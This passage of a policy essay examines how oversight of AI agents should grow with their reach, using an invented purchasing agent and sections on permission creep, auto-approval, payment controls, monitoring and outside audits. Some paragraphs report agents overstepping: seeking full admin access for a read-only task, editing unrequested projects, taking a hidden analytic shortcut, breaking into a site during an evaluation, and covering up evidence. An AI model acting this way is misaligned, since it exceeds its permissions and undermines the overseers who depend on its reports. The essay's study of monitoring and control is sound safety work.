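Splitting is also less attractive when an applicant has to earn a higher limit. In *What are the exact criteria for reaching higher API Usage Tier limits*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that using several accounts had split their spending and slowed their move to a higher tier. That deterrent is weak now that $500 buys the top tier, but identity checks could strengthen it. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that OpenAI wanted its check to tie each developer to one organisation, though this is Forrester's interpretation. Developers would gain much less from splitting if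 a platform also counted apps with the same owner or the same underlying software together.

### Harmless popular bots and harmful small ones

Size thresholds can waste reviewers' time on popular, harmless software and miss small apps that do damage. Discord avoids much of this waste by reviewing data use only in apps that take sensitive data. For example, a dice-rolling bot with a million users needs no data review if it responds only to slash commands.

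A harmful app that stays small is a harder problem because it doesn't trigger the review. A bot in one server of 5,000 people can read all their messages without Discord's review, and Discord relies on the server's administrators to choose bots carefully. Google's cap limits the number of victims, but an app can still steal email from 100 people. Lowering the threshold for more sensitive data helps, and for the most dangerous access the right threshold is probably zero, as in Trusted Access for Cyber.

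There is little public evidence on how well these reviews separate good apps from bad ones. In *Let's talk about verification*, the bot developer andre601 (2021) surveyed 39 other developers and found that Discord had flagged 17 of their bots for "inorganic growth" (growth that looked artificial). The flags seemed more common among bots on public lists that help people find bots. This suggests that Discord may have mistaken ordinary publicity for manipulation, but the sample is tiny and old, and developers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. To judge the current scheme, outsiders would need to know how many reviews uncover misuse and how many rejected apps turn out to be harmless.

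### What identity checks cost hobbyists

Many people write their first bot as teenagers, and some of them have no identity document. *Bot verification with an ID is a huge issue*, a post on Discord's feedback forum, complains that the ID check has made talented young developers give up their bots, that sending documents to a chat company is a privacy risk, and that the process is too slow. Another request, *Remove ID verification for Bots*, proposes replacing the check with something like a phone or postal code. Discord has marked it as not planned.

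Discord's *Bot Verification FAQ for Parents, Legal Guardians and Other Sponsors* offers guidance for adults, and a bot in fewer than 100 servers doesn't need verification. OpenAI is stricter about Trusted Access for Cyber, which individuals must be at least 18 to join. They also need a paid plan, a hardware key and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a government ID check. These requirements seem proportionate for a model that will write working attacks.

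Discord's identity check is harder to justify for a bot that runs quizzes than for an app that requests sensitive data. The best reason for the check is that without it, a banned developer could return the same day under another name, or spread one app across many accounts. But a developer whose bot takes no sensitive data has little to gain from splitting it. Discord could limit the check to apps that request such data, and let a teenager who wrote a quiz bot pass 100 servers with a confirmed phone number.

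## How agents gain permissions and money, and why supervision loosens

Platforms such as Google and Discord review an application's access at set points. Inside a company, an agent's access usually grows one small permission at a time, and often nobody reviews the total.

For example, one of the purchasing agent's client firms makes bicycle parts. In January its purchasing manager lets the agent read supplier quotes in one shared folder. The agent does this well, but she has to save every emailed quote to the folder by hand. In March she adds a connector, a ready-made link between an agent and another program, that lets it read and send email from her account. In May she wants it to place orders and pay invoices through the firm's accounting software. She would have to ask the IT department for a separate account, so she gives the agent her own login. The agent can then do everything she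 can in the software, including changing suppliers' bank details.

By summer the purchasing agent is asking for approval twenty times a day, and the person who reviews its requests starts clicking "don't ask again". In September the firm adds a second agent to match invoices with deliveries, and the purchasing agent gives it tasks and the access needed to do them.

Each step saved time and seemed reasonable. But in January, the agent could not have received a fraudster's email giving false new bank details for a supplier. In September, it can read that email, change the supplier's bank details and pay the next invoice without anyone's approval, although the firm has no more users than before.

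This firm is invented, but there is evidence for several of the steps. The remembered approvals are the best documented. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was rising by about a percentage point a week. Some of these rules are much broader than they look. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything a program can do on that computer.

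Agents also try to use more access than a task needs. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the attempt.

An agent may also use broad permissions in ways its owner didn't expect. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee said that users can't really see what an agent's sub-agents are doing or what instructions they have.

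Each of these steps begins with someone's consent, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a security evaluation.

### Why people seldom take access back

Somebody notices when an agent lacks a permission, because its work stops, but a permission it no longer needs causes no such interruption. To remove unneeded permissions, the purchasing manager would have to guess which ones the agent still uses, and a wrong guess could mean a missed payment. If she leaves the firm, her successor may not know the permissions exist.

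The software also often makes permissions hard to withdraw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems update their rules based on what the user allows or refuses while the agent works, but give the user no way to prevent or undo the update.

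That last design is risky because an approval may not express a preference. Salerno and colleagues warn that people often approve repeated requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. A system that learned from the purchasing manager's approvals on a busy Friday could treat them as standing permission.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most did better than the research proposals because users could usually edit permissions over time. But ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, let users grant access to a folder, but Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that access inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it, and users could reopen them at any time. The only permanent remedies the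 researchers found were changing the computer's own settings, where available, and uninstalling the app.

These products change quickly, so Anthropic may have fixed this since. The survey shows that withdrawing permissions is harder than it should be, but it doesn't measure how often users withdraw them or how many unused permissions firms leave in place.

### What people do as they gain experience

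The main evidence on how supervision changes comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with customers' own agents. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and compare newer accounts with more experienced ones.

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users could instead let it run without manual approval, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

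Interruptions also increased with experience. Users with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between the user's messages), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

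This is plausible, but the interruption figures support it less well than they seem to. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of interruptions came from users supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they wanted to take the next step themselves. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the same results less favourably, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

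There are other reasons for caution. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. These users may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may come from people discovering a setting, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that code is unusually easy to test. A purchasing manager can't check an invoice the way a developer can check a program, by running it.

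Customers' own agents show a related pattern, with humans involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. People cannot easily approve each step of a task with hundreds of steps, so they can end up supervising a smaller share of actions even if they trust agents no more than before.

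Salerno and colleagues provide evidence about why people loosen supervision. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

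The respondents were volunteers from professional contacts and online forums, and they described their own habits, so carelessness may be more common than they admitted. But about 70% said they paid closer attention when the work was important or risky, so experience isn't the only thing that determines how closely people watch. For example, a developer who ignores an agent writing tests may still check every change to a customer database.

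On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. New users no longer have to build up trust before most approval requests disappear.

### Earned autonomy against escalating oversight

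A successful agent usually builds a good record and gains wider reach at the same time. Earned autonomy would loosen its supervision because of the record, while escalating oversight would tighten it because of the reach.

Suppose the purchasing agent's clients behave like Claude Code users, and new clients let 20% of payments through without approval while experienced ones let through 40%. If the agent grows from handling 1,000 payments a day for fifty new firms to 100,000 a day for five thousand experienced firms, the number of unapproved payments rises from 200 to 40,000 a day. That is a two-hundredfold increase, while total payments rise only a hundredfold. The percentages are only illustrative, since paying invoices differs from writing code, but at any rates the increase in volume would be multiplied by the increase in the share that goes unapproved.

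The best argument for earned autonomy starts from the poor quality of the approvals it removes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to use their judgement when a decision warrants it. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to just 943.

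A good record is also evidence of an agent's reliability. If a firm watches a reliable agent as closely as a new one, it has less attention left for the new one. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening in Claude Code an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers also knew that none of the code was theirs, so they may have been more careless than people protecting their own work. But the gap is so wide that more careful testers probably would not have closed it.

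The strongest argument for escalating oversight is that the people who loosen supervision see only a small part of the risk. The purchasing manager judges the agent by her own firm's record. She can't see that 5,000 other managers are relaxing their checks in the same months, or that the agent's deployer has just moved them all to a new model. If the agent then pays the wrong suppliers, some of the loss will fall on companies that had no say in how closely she watched it. Even the combined record of all clients only puts an upper bound on the failure rate per task. Under the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on total failures grows in proportion to the number of tasks in the next stage.

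Replacing many human reviewers with one automated check also creates a shared weakness. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. An attacker who found a command that the check misses could use it against every firm that relied on the check, whereas at least a few human reviewers would be paying attention.

Neither argument refutes the other, and someone who accepts both should want to check individual payments less and the agent as a whole more.

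### Fewer approvals, with audits and limits in their place

That combination is worth testing on particular failures. The bicycle firm's agent can draw on €2 million, pays out about €60,000 a day and needs the manager's approval for any payment above €5,000. Suppose the manager lets it make larger payments to known suppliers without approval. In exchange, the bank caps the agent's total at €90,000 a day, an accountant compares payments with orders every morning, and the deployer hires an outside auditor to examine a sample of payments from all its clients. The sample grows with the number of clients.

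If the agent misreads a single large invoice, the firm is slightly worse off than before, because the manager might have caught an error that the accountant will find only the next morning. A known supplier will usually return the money, so the loss should be small.

The daily cap protects the firm much better than the old approval rule if an attacker takes over the agent. Under the old rule, the attacker could have emptied the account in payments of €5,000. The cap limits the loss to €90,000 if the accountant notices the next morning, and nobody has to approve anything.

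A flaw that affects all 5,000 clients on the same day is the hardest case. The agent could stay within every client's cap and still send €450 million to the wrong places. The auditor's sample would probably reveal such a widespread flaw, but only after the agent had sent the first payments. So in addition to the caps each client sets, the deployer needs a limit on the agent's total payments, or a rule that pauses the agent when several clients report similar errors.

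Some actions should still require approval, however good the agent's record is. Changing a supplier's bank details is hard to reverse, and rare enough that phoning the supplier to confirm adds little work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) reports that 57% of surveyed finance chiefs already require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode.

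The compromise therefore works for most failures if it includes a limit across all clients and keeps a few approvals. In practice, managers may well remove approvals before they have audits to replace them, because removing an approval takes one click, while an audit needs a budget, a contract and somebody to read the results. Neither Anthropic nor Salerno and colleagues measured whether anyone added audits as they dropped approvals, although 57.9% of the surveyed practitioners wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done. A deployer could make clients arrange audits first by offering "don't ask again" for payments only to those that had already set a daily cap and agreed to audits.

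Anthropic argues that it is too early for regulators to require particular forms of supervision, such as human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its evidence supports that objection, but the objection does not apply to a rule that requires an audit once an agent passes a certain volume of payments and lets the client decide which payments to approve.

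### Control through the payment system

Somebody has to be able to enforce caps and cut-offs, and for money that can be a bank or card network. Denton makes the general case in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. He works in payments operations at the Bank, but the blog does not represent the Bank's views.

Denton argues that payments are easy to count and that most pass through a few institutions, which can see and block them. Governments already rely on this to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws. He suggests registering the accounts that agents control, capping their value or volume, restricting what they may buy, flagging unusual transactions, and preparing emergency powers to cut agents off. Authorities could relax these measures if the fears behind them proved exaggerated.

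He goes too far in claiming that systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. The code agent described earlier moves no money, yet a bad update from it could damage 30,000 projects. Cutting off an agent's payments does more harm as more people depend on the agent, because thousands of suppliers might go unpaid. A bank would often do better to lower the agent's cap than to block its payments completely.

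Some banks have nevertheless begun by blocking agents. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking, which lets an outside service connect without the customer's password. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that other large American banks are restricting agents too. In November, JPMorgan also began blocking purchases by agents using card details that customers had simply given them, according to *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026).

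Axios reported that some agents reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The bank's policy makes sense even without such cases. An agent with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can, just as the purchasing agent could with the manager's login, and the bank may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent is acting.

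A bank can also give agents narrower permissions. Hong describes how Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to analyse investments and place trades. In August, customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

### Payment schemes built for agents

Card networks are trying to give agents their own identities. Visa requires companies to register the shopping agents they connect to its network. It also requires consumers to approve purchase instructions and identify themselves with passkeys, which replace passwords. A developer needs Visa's approval to move from test data to certification, and again to handle real payments. Merchants can then recognise an approved agent by its cryptographic signature, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The agent pays with a token,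 a substitute for the card number. Visa can tie the token to one agent and limit its spending, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*.

A spending limit alone doesn't show what the buyer agreed to. PYMNTS points out that if a company approves a renewal with one supplier and its agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, the agent can stay within the card's limit and still exceed its authority.

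The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in 2025 and later donated to an industry group, tries to solve this with signed instructions called mandates. Suppose the bicycle firm's manager wants up to €400 of tyres by Friday while she is away. Her agent drafts a mandate with that budget and the card it may use. She approves and signs it on a screen that no language model controls, so the agent can't alter what she sees. When the agent has chosen the tyres, it signs the final order with a key named in her mandate. The seller checks the order against her conditions, and the company that supplies the card credentials checks the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires both to use ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. The agent may not use the same mandate to approve several different purchases, and the signed records serve as evidence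 in a dispute.

This is a much better grant than a shared login because it is limited to one purpose, one budget and one agent. The specification doesn't yet cover how one shopping agent would pass a mandate to another, the step that made the bicycle firm's permissions hardest to follow.

Mandates also limit each buyer's risk separately. If 5,000 firms each sign sensible mandates, the agent's total spending can grow without anyone having approved it. Visa's published requirements cover identity, security and technical readiness, but they don't include a payment volume at which checks become stricter. A network that gives each agent a registered identity could add up that agent's payments, and the total could then serve as a trigger for stricter checks.

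*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers are still reluctant to let agents pay at all. Mastercard's digital chief, Pablo Fourez, expects them to gain confidence through use, a form of earned autonomy (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026). If shoppers behave like Claude Code users, they will approve fewer purchases individually as they grow used to their agents, so spending caps would be easiest to set in this early period.

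### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay without a bank. Whoever has the wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and usually nobody can reverse a payment. Developers can already build such agents. The overview of AP2 links to sample code for payments with no human present through x402, a protocol that programs typically use to pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. Anthropic's February study also found a group of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

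The simplest limit on an agent's spending is the wallet's balance. If an owner puts in €500 and doesn't set it to refill automatically, the agent can't lose more than €500 of the owner's money. This works well for small purchases but poorly for an agent that pays out €60,000 a day.

Denton argues that authorities would still have some control because most goods and labour are still sold for ordinary money, so agents would need exchanges to convert their cryptocurrency. He also expects activity to concentrate around a few exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which regulators could supervise. This argument is strongest for an agent that buys steel or pays wages, and weaker for one that earns cryptocurrency by selling a digital service and spends it on computing power, since that agent might never need an exchange. Regulators would then have to turn to the companies that rent out the computers.

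### Grants that expire unless someone renews them

An expiring grant is a permission that ends on a set date unless somebody renews it, so a forgotten permission lapses instead of staying in force as it usually would. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, which might be a few days for the tyres. Standing access, such as permission to read the firm's stock records, needs a longer period and a regular review, like Discord's yearly renewals for applications.

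How much expiring permissions help depends heavily on how people renew them. Suppose a firm gives its agent two new permissions a month and each lasts three months.

| Policy | Permissions in force after two years |
|---|---|
| No expiry | 48 |
| Expiry, with half renewed each time | 12 |
| Expiry, with 97% renewed each time | 43 |

The last row assumes that people renew permissions as readily as Claude Code users approve commands. In that case, expiry achieves little and adds a quarterly chore. The software could instead let a permission lapse if the agent hasn't used it since the last renewal, and ask people only about the rest. Someone other than the agent's daily user should have to renew the strongest permissions, such as changing bank details, and give a reason.

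Permissions can also expire sooner as an agent's reach grows. A deployer might review the purchasing agent's permissions once a year while it has fifty clients and every three months once it has five thousand. The agent's good record could still count in its favour at each review.

The main drawback is that a permission may lapse at a bad moment, such as the day before wages are due. A warning two weeks earlier would prevent most of these accidents, and the firm could let the agent keep reading records for a few days after its permission to spend ends. But the bicycle firm can't use expiring grants while its agent works through the manager's login, because the agent's access would end only when hers did. The firm would first have to make the IT request that she avoided in May.

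## What closer scrutiny consists of, and how it ends

Expiring permissions limit what an agent may do, but someone still has to check how it uses the permissions it keeps. Measures for this range from an entry in a register to outsiders working in the company's offices.

| Measure | What it can detect | Main cost | Part of reach that most calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and logs | Who runs the agent and what it did | Storage, privacy | Permissions |
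| Incident reports | Failures that somebody noticed | Staff time, reputation | Users |
| Sampled review | Common errors | Reviewers' hours | Money |
| Live monitoring | Errors that someone can still stop | Computing, false alarms | Money and permissions |
| Independent audit | Failures the deployer missed or hid | Fees, exposure of secrets | Dependencies |
| Researchers' access | Effects spread across many people | Preparing data, privacy | Users |
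| Insurance or reserves | Nothing, but they pay for losses | Premiums or idle capital | Money |
| Withdrawal plan | Clients who can't manage without the agent | Rehearsals, spare capacity | Dependencies |

Little settled guidance exists on how to combine these measures. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, the US standards agency. They found wide agreement that AI systems need monitoring after launch, but few validated methods for doing it. How often to monitor and how much to automate are still open questions.

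### Records, reports and samples

A register entry for the purchasing agent would list its deployer, its underlying model, its permissions and a person who can stop the agent at any hour. The entry would not detect problems itself, but without it, a bank that notices strange payments on a Sunday may not know whom to call.

Reading logs takes much more work than storing them. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study by Passi and Singh based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, cites a test in which five agents worked together to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They exchanged 90 messages, and the record ran to 7,230 words. A useful log of payments would let a reader go straight from one payment to the invoice and instruction behind it. The deployer should also keep the log where the agent can't edit it. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems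 were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed, but they let a regulator link odd payments at two firms that have no contact with each other. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance what counts as an incident, and to include unauthorised tool use and faulty methods as well as security breaches. A deployer can still leave things out of its reports, as Cruise did, so a regulator should compare them with complaints from clients and their banks.

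Sampled review finds errors that nobody has complained about. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen payments and finds nothing wrong, the 3/*n* rule puts the error rate below about 1%. For an agent that made 1,000 payments, that means at most about 10 bad ones. For an agent that made 100,000, it means up to about 1,000, and the reviewer would have to check roughly 30,000 payments to lower the bound to 10. If the aim is to limit total harm, samples therefore have to grow with the number of payments, and human reviewers soon can't keep up.

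The reviewer also has to look at how the agent got its answer. In a laboratory test, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent used the speed of a single fly instead. By chance, that speed was close to the group's average, so the answer passed, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A purchasing agent that copied last month's invoice could pay the right amount every month until a price changed.

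### Why people make poor monitors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight wears down the person doing it. Agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them. People grow careless about approvals, and because the agent now does the work, they also lose the practice they need to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

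This position paper relies heavily on research into other kinds of automation, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The paid testers described earlier stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which is more direct evidence of poor attention, though not of fading skill.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the finished work. But they also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and a purchasing manager has no equivalent tests to run.

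Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. This should help, but it won't let one person read 100,000 payments. Giving people less to watch is more promising. One researcher in the biology laboratory checked an analysis of walking flies with a simple plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. The purchasing agent's deployer could watch the number of suppliers whose bank details changed that day, which would jump if a fraudster had fooled the agent at many firms.

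Such signals miss subtler faults. The same researcher described an error that shifts every label by one video frame but leaves the plot looking plausible. A person who notices a problem needs the power to act on it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to redo its work, and give those people time to do so. Otherwise the nearest employee takes the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

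### Screening everything cheaply

Live monitoring at this scale has to be mostly automatic. Suppose a strong AI model can analyse a payment, with its invoice and the agent's reasoning, for 50 cents. At 100,000 payments a day, analysing them all costs €50,000 a day. A cheap screening program might cost one cent per payment and flag 2% of them for full analysis. Screening and analysis would then cost €1,000 each, cutting the total by 96%. If the strong model passes 100 cases a day to a person who spends five minutes on each, one employee can handle them, whereas checking every payment by hand at that speed would take more than a thousand people.

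Screening payments first saves money, but a bad payment that the screen misses never gets a full analysis. If the screen catches 80% of bad payments and the full analysis catches 95% of those it receives, the two together catch 76%. To find what the screen misses, the deployer can also send a random 1% of unflagged payments for full analysis, which costs about €490 a day in this example. That would reveal the screen's common failures, though probably not rare ones.

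Cheap monitors may also fall behind the agents they watch. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another for signs that it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A deployer that moves its purchasing agent to a stronger model should therefore test its monitor again, even if the number of clients hasn't changed.

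Someone should also test the monitor by attacking it. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic that spring also found several.

### Outsiders inside the company

An independent audit can find what a deployer has overlooked or would prefer not to report. It is most useful when many people depend on a system and can't inspect it themselves. So far, the most ambitious experiments with such audits involve developers of frontier models, not companies that deploy agents.

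Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access.

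For risks from misaligned AI, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessment of one model at its public release. Periodic assessment suits escalating oversight because a system's reach changes between releases. In October, METR also proposed ways to better inform the public about the danger that developers lose control of advanced AI. Its 2025 advice to the US government had suggested preparing to require reports of deployments "above some threshold of scale", which is close to using reach as the trigger for scrutiny.

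One of the first results of such access was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. For another, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and could publish its main conclusions, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning that rests on it.

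Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has since publicly disagreed with the company in the November reviews, so its access has had some value. But the objection about revocation still holds, and it matters most when METR's findings are worst.

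Some people also distrust the available evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI risk. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that would bar AI companies from owning their evaluators, doing other significant business with them or tying their pay to what they find. These rules address financial conflicts of interest better than personal ties.

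Researchers also disagree about whether auditors have anything definite to audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies in effect that companies seldom make claims precise enough for this, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She is probably right about that risk. The purchasing agent is much easier to audit, because its deployer could claim that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account, and an auditor could test the claim on a sample. Audits of payments and permissions can therefore begin before there are settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk.

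Auditors mostly answer the questions in their contract. Outside researchers can investigate other questions, such as whether the agent steers thousands of clients away from small suppliers. No single client would notice this, so the case for giving researchers access gets stronger as the number of users grows.

### Paying for what the checks miss

Insurance and reserves compensate victims after the other measures have failed. Suppose the purchasing agent pays out €84 million a day, a fault misdirects a full day's payments, and the banks recover 80%, leaving a loss of €16.8 million. If this has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is €168,000 a year, but the insurer needs access to the full €16.8 million because every client would claim at once. Premiums may therefore be much higher than the expected loss.

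An insurer that has to pay such claims also has a reason to inspect the agent and to charge less for lower payment caps. But with hardly any past failures to study, it will have trouble setting a price. A reserve avoids the pricing problem but ties up money that a small deployer may not have. Neither insurance nor a reserve would restore a companion app to someone who relied on it.

### Withdrawing a system that people rely on

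Withdrawing a system gets harder faster than its number of clients grows. Suppose rival services can take on 100 of the purchasing agent's clients a week. If the agent has 50 clients when it stops, the last one waits half a week. If it has 5,000, the last one waits 50 weeks. The total waiting time for *n* clients is roughly *n*²/200 client-weeks, so increasing the number of clients a hundredfold, from 50 to 5,000, increases the total wait ten-thousandfold, from 12.5 client-weeks to 125,000. Rivals would hire more staff in such a crisis, but by then many clients would also have dismissed the people who used to do their purchasing.

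People can also depend on a system emotionally. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some compared its removal to losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In late January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. OpenAI removed the model despite more protests.

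On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is several hundred thousand people, and they were probably the ones who would miss the model most. Two weeks is a short time to give up a companion, even if it is long enough to learn a new program. But critics had faulted GPT-4o for flattering its users, so the manner that made people attached to it was partly a reason to withdraw it. A developer that looks for such attachment early can deal with it while it affects fewer people.

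Character.AI, a companion service once worth over $1 billion, had less control over its date than OpenAI. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company could sell its users' chats along with its other assets, but 42 state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. In announcing the sale, Character.AI promised that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Minors would therefore lose their accounts, and adults who kept their companions would have their intimate conversations handed to a new owner.

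Large banks must have a resolution plan, or "living will", which describes how the authorities could wind the bank down without a public rescue or a halt to essential services. In the United States, the banks write these plans and regulators judge whether they would work. In December 2016, regulators decided that Wells Fargo had not fixed the weaknesses in its plan, and barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying nonbank businesses until it did. Wells Fargo satisfied the regulators the following April. An AI regulator could similarly stop a deployer from adding clients until it can show that its existing clients could manage without its agent.

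Authorities don't always follow their plans in a crisis. The Swiss had one for Credit Suisse but arranged its sale instead. Bank plans also deal mainly with a firm that has run out of money but whose services should continue. Such a plan would suit a bankrupt deployer with a sound agent, since an administrator could keep the agent running for 90 days on money set aside in advance. Deployers should rehearse both this plan and one for a solvent deployer with a dangerous agent, in which the agent stops within minutes and clients fall back on an earlier version or on manual payments.

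### A ladder for the purchasing agent

These measures could fit together in four levels, as in this invented scheme. The agent enters a level when any one of its figures reaches that level's threshold, and it keeps the duties of the levels below. A dependent is any client or supplier that would suffer serious harm if the agent stopped working for a week.

| Level | Client firms | Paid out per day | Dependents | Duties added |
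|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | Any | Register entry, protected logs, incident reports, tested off switch |
| 2 | 100 | €5 million | 50 | Daily cap for each client, sampled review, automatic screening of every payment |
| 3 | 1,000 | €50 million | 500 | Yearly outside audit, staff on call who can pause all payments, insurance or a reserve, rehearsed withdrawal plan |
| 4 | 5,000 | €250 million | 2,500 | Resident outside evaluators, data for approved researchers, cap on total payments, no new clients unless the withdrawal plan works |

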